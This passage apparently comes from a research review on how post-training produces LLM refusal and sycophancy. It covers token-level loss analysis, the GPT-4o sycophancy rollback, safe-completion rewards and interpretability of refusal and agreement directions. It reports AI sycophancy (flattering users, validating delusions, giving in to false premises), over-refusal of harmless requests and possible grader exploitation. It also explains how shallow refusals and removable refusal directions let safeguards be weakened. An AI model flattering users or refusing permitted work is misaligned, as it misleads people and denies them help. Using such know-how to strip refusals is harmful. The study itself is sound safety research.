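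$$L = -\log \pi(r_1 \mid x) \;-\; \sum_{t=2}^{n} \log \pi(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})$$

At each position, the gradient on the logits is the predicted distribution minus the target. If the model gives the target token a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the length of this gradient is at most $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$. Suppose a base model gives the refusal's first token a probability of 0.1 and each later token 0.95. The error on the target is then 0.9 at the first position and 0.05 at the others, so the gradient is by far the largest at the first position.

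That push can change the behaviour almost completely. Suppose a model begins 90% of its responses by complying and 10% by refusing, and continues the way it began 95% of the time. It gives a harmful response $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 86\%$ of the time. If training makes the model begin with a refusal 99% of the time but doesn't change how it continues, the rate of harmful responses falls to about 6%.

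Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, prove this for SFT and DPO, assuming that the base model becomes nearly certain of each next token once a response is under way. In their measurements on two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first positions, but only to around 0.5.

At a probability of 0.5, the later tokens still produce sizeable gradients. Lyu and colleagues reply that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where the same thing can usually be said in several ways. On that view, much of the later gradient teaches the model how to word a response that is already a refusal. This is plausible, but weaker than the theorem's assumption. The theorem also limits how far the weights can move in total, so it explains how the concentration begins better than it describes a long training run.

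*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a more general reason. Early tokens influence all later predictions, so they receive gradients from more terms of the loss. The base model's ability to complete a refusal explains why refusals in particular depend so heavily on their openings, but the gradient argument doesn't, because it applies to every kind of response.

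### Training beyond the opening

Neither SFT nor reinforcement learning does much to change a model's predictions later in a harmful response. SFT data rarely contain a response that starts to comply and then refuses, because people don't write that way. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses. Once the model nearly always starts its response to a harmful request with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful start that the reward could penalise.

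DPO uses complete harmful responses as the rejected half of each pair, but it can also satisfy much of its objective by changing the probabilities of the opening tokens. In the example above, raising the probability of the refusing start from 0.10 to 0.99 and lowering that of the complying start from 0.90 to 0.01 changes the difference in log-probability by about 6.8. With $\beta = 0.5$, the weight on that pair's update falls from 0.5 to about 0.03, so training on it nearly stops. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls only to 0.34, so the later tokens still receive larger updates.

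Qi and colleagues supplied the missing cases with "safety recovery examples". Each consists of a harmful prompt $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and a refusal $r$. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on

$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

with 256 harmful examples and $\alpha = 0.2$. Half the time $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it was between 1 and 100. The second term used ordinary prompts $x'$ with the original model's own answers $y'$, to keep the model's other behaviour stable.

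After this training, the model's predictions continued to differ from the base model's much further into harmful answers. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, its win rate against a reference model fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Refusals that depend only on their opening are fragile, and the deeper training made the model's refusals more robust.

Training on recovery examples did not make the model better at choosing what to refuse. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* applied the same kind of training to Llama 2, using a mix of harmful and ordinary prompts. The model's refusal rate rose from 22% to 67% on prompts from which GPT-4o had removed the harmful intent. Recovery examples teach a model to refuse at more points in a response, but they add no information about which feature of the prompt should cause the refusal.

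Later studies suggest that shallow training is common but avoidable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly DPO suppressed each token of harmful responses. Presenting the training pairs in stages gave about three times as much total suppression as standard DPO. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with standard DPO. So even with a DPO objective, how much training changes responses beyond their opening tokens depends on how developers organise it.

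The largest change can also come after the opening of a response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before deciding whether to answer it. The trained model's predictions differed from the untrained model's throughout the assessment. The difference was largest near the token that states the decision, then faded. This fits the explanation from the loss, since the largest change comes where the response commits to refusing or answering.

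A model can have information about harm that it doesn't use to stop a harmful answer, so small changes in later predictions don't mean that the model no longer represents harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally introduce an assistant's reply into the middle of responses and probed the activations there. Harmful and harmless responses were easier to tell apart when the tokens were inserted further into the text. The difference was much harder to detect at the ordinary tokens of the response.

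### Refusal and sycophancy compared

Models are trained to refuse certain requests, but they learn to refuse more than intended. Sycophancy is mostly a side effect of training for something else. The same kind of update produces both behaviors: lowering the loss on "Sorry" after a harmful prompt, or on "You're right" after an objection, raises the logits of those tokens. Because prompts share the same weights, the update also affects responses to other prompts.

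The difference matters most when developers try to correct the behaviour. For refusal, they can write harmful prompts that call for refusal and similar harmless ones that call for an answer. They can also reduce over-refusal by rewording a few hundred refusals. In OLMo 3, however, the increase in capitulation came from the contrast between two teacher models across many pairs, and removing tens of thousands of suspected pairs had little effect.

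The distinction isn't absolute, because nobody intends over-refusal and some of the rubrics that made models more sycophantic explicitly rewarded agreement. The style of a response can also have unintended effects on both behaviours, as with Ibrahim and colleagues' warm rewrites and Kim and Kim's polite opening.

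## Deployed systems: the GPT-4o update and a change in refusal training

Controlled experiments can isolate one cause, but they mostly use small models and simulated users. In 2025, OpenAI made two updates to ChatGPT that affected hundreds of millions of people, and each combined several changes to training. The GPT-4o update accidentally made the model more sycophantic, while the change in refusal training deliberately altered how models respond to risky requests.

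### The update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Lambert reproduces an exchange in which a user claims to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model calls this "incredibly powerful".

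By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI explained the episode in two posts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared on 29 April, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May.

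The rollback is the strongest evidence about the cause. The behaviour appeared with the update, and OpenAI reports more balanced responses after restoring the old version, so something in the update was responsible. But the old version also had sycophancy issues, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*.

### OpenAI's diagnosis

It is much less certain which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update combined changes to how the model used user feedback, memory and newer data, including an additional reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

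OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI calls this an "early assessment". It also says that memory, which lets ChatGPT use information from earlier conversations, made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase.

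The two posts describe the role of user feedback slightly differently. In the first, OpenAI says that it generally uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models, and that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, it describes the reward based on these ratings as new. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood this to be the first time OpenAI had added such a reward. Both descriptions could be right if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way.

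The diagnosis is plausible in theory. Under ideal optimisation, agreement changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward, and covariances add up across signals. For a primary reward $r_1$ and a user-feedback reward $r_2$ with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(g,\; w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2) = w_1\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, r_1) + w_2\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, r_2)$$

where $g$ again marks agreeing responses. Suppose the covariance is −0.10 for the primary reward and +0.15 for user feedback. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the total is −0.05 and training reduces agreement. With equal weights it is +0.025 and training increases agreement, although neither signal has changed.

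Changes that look harmless separately can also cause a problem together. If the total starts at −0.05 and each of three changes adds 0.02, any one of them leaves it negative, but all three make it positive. This fits OpenAI's statement that each change had looked beneficial on its own. But OpenAI's launch process didn't test for sycophancy, so testing each change separately might have missed even a large effect.

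Lambert goes further than OpenAI and writes that the new signal overpowered the primary rewards. His intuition is that reinforcement learning always optimises whichever objective is easiest to move. The formula partly supports this. If a model's responses to a prompt are about equally correct but differ a lot in how much users like them, user feedback can dominate the update even with a small weight. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether this happened, because the company has not published the reward weights or the scores.

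OpenAI has not published retraining runs that isolate the effect of the new reward or any of the other changes, so its explanation of the cause remains an informed guess by people who could see the data.

### Why the launch tests missed it

OpenAI tested the update on fixed sets of prompts and in an A/B test that gave a small number of users the new version, and the results generally looked good. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model on those same ratings. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of accuracy would likely do well on them, so the A/B test wasn't an independent check on the new reward.

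Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. In Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, however, employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Four employees also said users in the test were more likely to return to this version daily. OpenAI launched it because of the positive user results, a decision it later called wrong.

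OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour or personality problems block a launch even when A/B results are good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for volunteers and clearer announcements of small updates. OpenAI had already said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could help if users come to regret being flattered, but it would still reward sycophancy towards users who never find out that the model misled them.

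### Later measurements of OpenAI's models

According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as part of the reward in training GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests, the fast model's responses were sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o's for free users and 75% less often for paying users.

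The A/B test figures come from a random sample of real conversations, which outside researchers can't obtain. But GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many ways besides this reward, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reward contributed. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the test used the same grader as training. If it did, the model could have improved its score partly by exploiting the grader's mistakes.

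An independent test suggests that at least some of the improvement is real. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another language model played a user with conspiratorial, delusional or pseudoscientific ideas, and two research assistants graded each reply. In ChatGPT's normal chat interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcement of delusions and harmful advice) as GPT-5. GPT-5 was less sycophantic, but graders still found nearly one sycophantic act per turn. The graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 across the individual behaviours).

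Kirgis and colleagues also tested the models through the API, the interface for software developers. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour there as in the chat interface, although OpenAI's documentation presents the API versions as a way to evaluate the chat models. If both versions had the same weights, something outside the model, such as the system prompt, made a large difference.

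The API version of GPT-5 also changed over time. In August 2025 it showed roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour, and by early October the ratio had reversed. GPT-4o's results stayed about the same over these two months, so a difference in test procedure is a less likely explanation for the change. An outsider who compares two named OpenAI models may therefore be testing versions or settings that differ from those other users saw.

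More recent tests show that sustained pressure can still lead models to agree with users. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a stubborn user for up to 25 turns, choosing new arguments in response to the tested model's replies. The user's question contained a false factual premise in half of the test and a stereotype in the other half. The table shows how often each model ended up asserting the user's premise as generally true.

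| Model | False fact, by turn 5 | False fact, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

OpenAI's model gave in least often, but it still did so on most of the false facts. The false-fact rates include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model did not give the correction in its first reply. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the conversations, including its own, and agreed with a human annotator on 88 of 100 sampled turns.

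A smaller study, *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026), graded advice on dementia care against seven criteria. GPT-5 met all seven at the lowest level of social pressure and an average of four at the highest. The study calls GPT-5 the most robust model. GPT-5 did score highest under the most pressure, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell by less, from 5.2 to 3.2.

These tests use different prompts and scoring, so they don't form a trend. None of them measured the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew.

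### From refusing requests to scoring outputs

With GPT-5, OpenAI also changed its safety training. Its earlier models learned either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the intent the prompt suggested. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows a weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. The reasoning model o3 fully answered the request worded like an engineering problem but refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. This sensitivity to wording can let harmful details through as well as cause over-refusal.

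The new method, called safe completions, starts with SFT. A model receives a request together with OpenAI's written safety policy, reasons about the policy and answers. Another model removes unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the model to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the request alone. An answer can be a full response, general guidance that leaves out dangerous details, or a refusal that gives a short reason and suggests alternatives.

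Reinforcement learning then gives each response the reward

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $h$ measures helpfulness and $s$ measures safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation of the policy gets $s = 0$, a minor one gets an intermediate score and a compliant response gets $s = 1$. A response can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering safe alternatives. The following made-up scores show how the reward works for a request that could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

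| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bare refusal | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| General overview | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Overview with a few risky details | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

Because the scores are multiplied rather than added, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation, and a bare refusal earns almost nothing. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximizing helpfulness while strictly following the policy, but the reward is less strict. In the last row, an answer with a minor violation scores slightly higher than the fully compliant overview because the violation makes it more helpful.

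OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour. Under the old policy, models had to refuse requests for advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The decision now depends on whether the response would make harm materially easier, so a model may describe car thieves' common methods in broad terms. It should still refuse if the user clearly states an intention to cause harm.

### What the comparison found

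OpenAI published a controlled comparison for safe completions, which it did not do for the GPT-4o update. Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe completions, and kept the architecture, pretraining and other post-training the same. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and had a language model grade the responses. The safe-completion model was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about as safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. It did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with illegal acts, although Yuan and colleagues argue that the additional failures were probably less serious.

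Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. The scale explains part of this gain. A bare refusal scores 1, a response that only adds safety advice 2, and one that offers useful alternatives 3. A model that refused the same requests but explained itself better would therefore score higher. Yuan and colleagues measured helpfulness instead of refusal rates, so their results can't be compared directly with over-refusal rates on benchmarks such as XSTest.

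Human reviewers also read pairs of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They used their own judgment and did not see OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Responses rated safe | Judged more helpful than the paired model |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair: safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

This is better evidence than the automatic grades, because the reviewers weren't applying the policy that OpenAI had trained the models to follow. But it comes from the developer, and outsiders don't have the prompts or the weights of the controlled pair.

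Unsafe responses also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These two models differ in far more than their safety training, but severity also fell in the controlled pair, which makes it more likely that safe completions contributed to the difference.

Even the controlled comparison doesn't show that the new reward caused the improvement, because the SFT examples changed too. The new examples replaced many stock refusals with responses tailored to the request. In Kim and Kim's experiments, a similar change reduced over-refusal without reinforcement learning. OpenAI could separate the two effects by training a model on the new SFT examples with the old reward.

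The effect of safe completions on the deployed models is even harder to isolate. In OpenAI's tests on realistic conversations, GPT-5's fast model was safer than GPT-4o on requests for illicit help but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI credits safe completions with the improvements and describes the sexual-exploitation failures as low in severity. Because the two models differ in many ways, the comparison doesn't show whether safe completions caused the improvements or contributed to the declines.

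## Interpretability: how trained models carry out refusal and agreement

Training objectives don't specify what a network should compute before it writes "I'm sorry" or "You're right". Researchers can examine that computation only in models whose weights they have, so the evidence comes from open models, mostly with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and may not apply to ChatGPT. Researchers have found variables in these models that don't appear in any training loss, including an estimate of how harmful a request is, which doesn't always match whether the model refuses it.

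### The refusal direction

Much of this work builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Its researchers ran chat models on harmful and harmless instructions and subtracted the average activations:

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{harmful}}\big[h(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{harmless}}\big[h(x)\big]$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation for prompt $x$ at a chosen layer and token. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual requests and keeps the difference between the two groups. When the researchers added the direction $r$ to a model's activations on harmless instructions, the model refused them. Refusals of harmful requests also depended on this direction.

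So this one change to a model's activations can make it refuse a harmless request. It is still unclear what $r$ represents, because the harmful prompts were also the ones the models refused, and they probably contained more alarming words. $r$ could reflect harmfulness, vocabulary, an impending refusal or a mixture of these.

Steering can mislead researchers about how a model normally refuses, as a toy network shows. The network's activation has two coordinates, $u$ and $v$, and later layers compute a refusal logit of $4u + 4v - 2$. For ordinary prompts, $u$ is 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if it isn't, while $v$ is always 0. The network refuses harmful requests with probability 0.88 and harmless ones with probability 0.12. Adding 1 to $v$ on a harmless prompt raises the probability of refusal to 0.88, although $v$ contributes nothing to the network's refusals of ordinary prompts.

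Removing a direction is often a stricter test. Here, removing $v$ correctly changes nothing. But removing the diagonal direction (1, 1) moves a harmful prompt from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5) and lowers its refusal probability to 0.12. This makes the diagonal look necessary, although ordinary prompts differ only along $u$. Both tests show that the output is sensitive to a direction. To find out whether the model normally uses that direction, researchers also have to measure how activations vary without intervention.

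### Cones and kinds of refusal

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) challenged the idea of a single direction. Instead of averaging activations, its researchers used optimisation to search for several perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_k$ such that every combination

$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

controls refusal. These combinations form a cone. The researchers tested each cone by sampling 256 vectors from it, and they found working cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

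So no single vector is *the* refusal direction, but a five-dimensional cone isn't evidence of five mechanisms. The toy network has a two-dimensional cone because any sufficiently large non-negative mixture of $u$ and $v$ causes refusal, yet the network uses only $u$ to refuse. Perpendicular vectors can also change each other's effects through later nonlinear layers. As *Minionese* (2026) notes in its summary of this work, identifying distinct mechanisms requires accounting for nonlinear as well as linear effects.

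Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for eleven sets of prompts that represent different reasons to decline, including hate speech, requests with missing information, requests that exceed a model's abilities, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. Random pairs in a space with 3,584 dimensions would usually have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so these directions are clearly related but not the same.

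Adding any of these directions had almost the same effect on how often a model refused. As the strength of the added direction increased, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. The choice of direction mostly changed the form of the reply, which might cite a policy, ask for clarification or gently change the subject. With the safety direction removed, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety, so those refusals must depend partly on something else.

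Joad and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders, which re-express an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Some features were active across many kinds of refusal, while others were specific to a style or subject. This fits the steering results, since adding any of the directions would increase the shared features. The researchers say they intervened to test whether the directions are relevant to refusal "rather than to establish causal mediation".

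### Harmful and refused are different

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. They did this with Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

They read the activations at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the chat template that follows it. The template tokens matter for refusal. Without them, Llama 3 refused 59% of harmful instructions instead of 96%. At each position, the researchers scored an activation by

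$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\mathrm{refused\ harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\mathrm{accepted\ harmless}})$$

where each $\mu$ is the average activation of prompts that the model handled correctly. A positive score means that the prompt is closer to the harmful requests that the model refused.

At the end of the instruction, the prompts mostly grouped by harmfulness. Harmless requests that the model refused were, on average, closer to the harmless group. At the end of the template, the same requests were closer to the refused group.

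Kim and Kim's model may have refused the balloon question because of its wording or because of a mistaken estimate of harm. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a model can over-refuse without a wrong estimate of harm, though they did not test Kim and Kim's model. These results are averages, so the tested models may still have misjudged some prompts. Zhao and colleagues also caution that zero may not be the right dividing line between the groups.

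To test causation, researchers appended a question to harmless instructions, such as whether the prompt could cause harm. The model normally answers "No". It tended to switch to an affirmative answer such as "Certainly" when they added the harmfulness direction to its activations, but tended to keep answering "No" when they added the refusal direction instead.

The affirmative answers are the stronger evidence in this test, because a direction that only triggered refusals would be unlikely to produce them. The unchanged answers are harder to interpret because "No" is also a way to refuse. The refusal direction may make that word more likely and so hide any change in the model's estimate of harm.

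### Knowledge and safety refusals under one protocol

In September 2026, Son and colleagues compared knowledge refusals with safety refusals. Released models learn the two at different and often undisclosed stages, so the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it on data for both, using the same SFT settings. The order of the two datasets mattered a great deal. The table shows the share of safe XSTest prompts that each version refused.

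| Additional training | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 35% | 83% |
| Knowledge refusals only | 60% | 55% | 69% |
| Safety refusals only | 12% | 20% | 80% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 15% | 18% | 32% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 75% | 66% | 84% |
| Both mixed together | 16% | 22% | 36% |

The safety-first order also damaged general ability. Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell from 63% to 47%, but only to 62% with the knowledge-first order. Son and colleagues suggest that safety training broadly suppresses responses when knowledge training follows it. A simpler explanation, that the later dataset partly overwrote the effect of the earlier one, works about as well for Llama and Qwen. The safety data also taught the models to avoid unnecessary refusals, so this training would have more effect if it came last. Gemma doesn't fit this explanation as well, because neither dataset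 alone brought its rate below 69%, but knowledge training followed by safety training brought it to 32%.

Son and colleagues used 213 sets of matched requests to compute a knowledge direction and a safety direction inside each model. Each set had an unanswerable request, an unsafe one and an answerable control for both. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models (three original and three knowledge-first). The original chat models already had this similarity, so the new training didn't create it.

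Son and colleagues also split each direction, scaled to length one, into a shared part of length 0.92 to 0.95 and a remainder of length 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths add no information beyond the cosine, because if two unit vectors have cosine $c$, the projection of each onto the line midway between them has length $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$.

A probe trained to separate unsafe requests from their controls also separated unanswerable requests from theirs, with 80% to 86% accuracy. A probe trained on unanswerable requests was only 58% to 63% accurate on unsafe ones, where chance is 50%. Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusals rely more heavily on the shared part. But the unanswerable requests often concern invented people or documents, so a probe trained on them could learn to detect unfamiliar names, which wouldn't help it identify a request for a real person's phone number as unsafe.

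The two kinds of refusal differed most clearly in the last layers. Son and colleagues applied the logit lens, which passes an intermediate activation through the model's output layer to show which words it corresponds to. In the tuned Llama model, the shared direction corresponded to words like "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the knowledge-refusal and safety-refusal directions separated "presently", on the knowledge side, from "illegal" and "privacy", on the safety side. They therefore describe the model as first committing to refuse and then specifying why.

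The evidence from steering was uneven across models. Adding either direction made the tuned Llama model refuse many more of the harmless controls, but the effect was moderate in Qwen and small in Gemma, even though the two directions were similar in all three. The researchers detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "unfortunately", so a model that apologised and then answered would count as refusing. This could inflate the refusal counts, because the shared direction makes "sorry" more likely. The researchers kept only prompt sets that all six models handled as intended, so the results may not apply to borderline requests.

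### Praise and two kinds of agreement

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sycophancy has a single internal source. It separated sycophantic agreement, in which the model repeats a user's false claim, from genuine agreement with a true claim and from exaggerated praise of the user. It used questions about simple sums and facts that the model answered correctly when the user stated no view.

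The direction for each behaviour was the average activation of responses that showed it minus the average activation of all other responses. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in the last layers. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

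Steering changed each behaviour largely separately. The table shows the change in percentage points, averaged over layers.

| Model | Direction added or subtracted | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
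| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

This is good evidence against a single agreement feature that operates whether the user is right or wrong. But it doesn't show that the models have a dedicated variable for sycophantic agreement, because two more ordinary features could produce the same pattern. Suppose one feature records whether the answer matches the user's claim, with size $A$, and another records whether the answer is true, with size $T$. If all four combinations are equally common, subtracting averages gives

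$$w_{\mathrm{sycophantic}} \propto (A, -T), \qquad w_{\mathrm{genuine}} \propto (A, T), \qquad \cos = \frac{A^2 - T^2}{A^2 + T^2}$$

If the truth feature grows from 7% to 93% of the size of the agreement feature, the cosine falls from 0.99 to 0.07. The divergence between early and middle layers could therefore simply reflect the network computing which answers are true.

The same two features would also make steering selective. Adding the sycophantic direction would push the model towards agreeing and towards false answers. Both effects would make the user's answer more likely when it is wrong, but they would oppose each other when it is right, so genuine agreement would hardly change. One could test this by subtracting the sycophantic direction from the genuine-agreement direction and comparing the result with a truth direction computed from text without a user. Vennemeyer and colleagues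 leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty.

The separation was weaker on more realistic tests. On questions about common misconceptions, steering along the sycophantic direction changed the targeted behaviour 4.5 times as much as any other. In conversations with repeated pressure, it made Qwen3-30B give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine direction. But it increased the number of times the model changed its position by only 0.14, compared with 0.10 for the genuine direction. Neither test contained natural examples of praise.

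Earlier researchers had steered "sycophancy" without separating these behaviours. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction computed from mixed examples overlaps with several underlying directions, so steering with it can affect them all at once. Successful steering with such a vector is therefore weak evidence that sycophancy is a single behaviour. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* that the choice of examples determines how reliably researchers can find the features responsible for a behaviour.

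### Attention heads and capitulation

Other researchers have studied where in the network sycophancy arises. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) examines capitulation in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each layer of these models has attention heads, which move information from one token to another, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. The residual stream carries their combined results from layer to layer.

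The researchers trained probes to distinguish conversations in which the model gave up a correct answer from those in which it kept one. In Gemma, probes on the residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy and probes on the MLPs reached 97.3%. But the labelled conversations include the model's second reply, so the probes may have partly detected the wording of an apology. Steering along the probes' directions gave different results. The table shows how often a correct answer became wrong after the user objected.

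| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction, MLPs | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

The MLP probes were highly accurate, but steering the MLPs along the probes' directions (42.6%) did no better than steering them in a random direction (44.7%). Researchers therefore cannot always use the information a probe detects to change the behaviour. Steering the attention heads worked best in both models, although in Llama a random direction in the heads accounts for 9 of the 27 points. Gemma's improvement is small, and the published percentages would fit a test of 164 questions where abandoned answers fell from 35 to 31.

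The effect carried over only partly to other questions. On MMLU, Gemma's rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4%, but on a set of school science questions it fell by less than one percentage point. For Llama, the system prompt reduced the MMLU rate slightly more than steering did.

The heads with the most accurate probes attended more to the end of the conversation, including the user's objection and the model's own apology. Genadi and colleagues suggest that steering works because it makes the model rely less on the objection. The attention patterns are only correlational evidence, as they acknowledge, because they did not change the patterns to see what happens. In one example, the steered model still apologised and said that the user was "absolutely correct" to question it, but kept its correct answer. Apologising and changing the answer therefore seem to be at least partly separate.

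They also compared their direction with a truthfulness direction that other researchers had found. The truthfulness direction improved accuracy but did little to stop the model from changing correct answers. The two directions were slightly opposed (mean cosine −0.22).

### Which layers matter

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied deference in seven models with about 7 billion parameters. When a user claimed to believe a wrong answer to an MMLU question, the models chose that answer 63.7% of the time on average. This figure overstates how often the models abandoned knowledge they had, because it includes questions they would have got wrong anyway.

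The researchers used the logit lens to track which answer Llama-3.1-8B favoured after each of its 32 layers. Up to about layer 16, it had no clear preference. Between layers 16 and 19, it began to favour the correct answer if the prompt stated no opinion, and the user's answer if it did. When the prompt included the user's opinion, the correct answer never gained a strong lead. Despite the paper's title, this looks more like the user's claim interfering with recall than like the model recalling the truth and then overriding it. But the logit lens detects only what the output layer can already decode, so the correct answer may have been present in another form.

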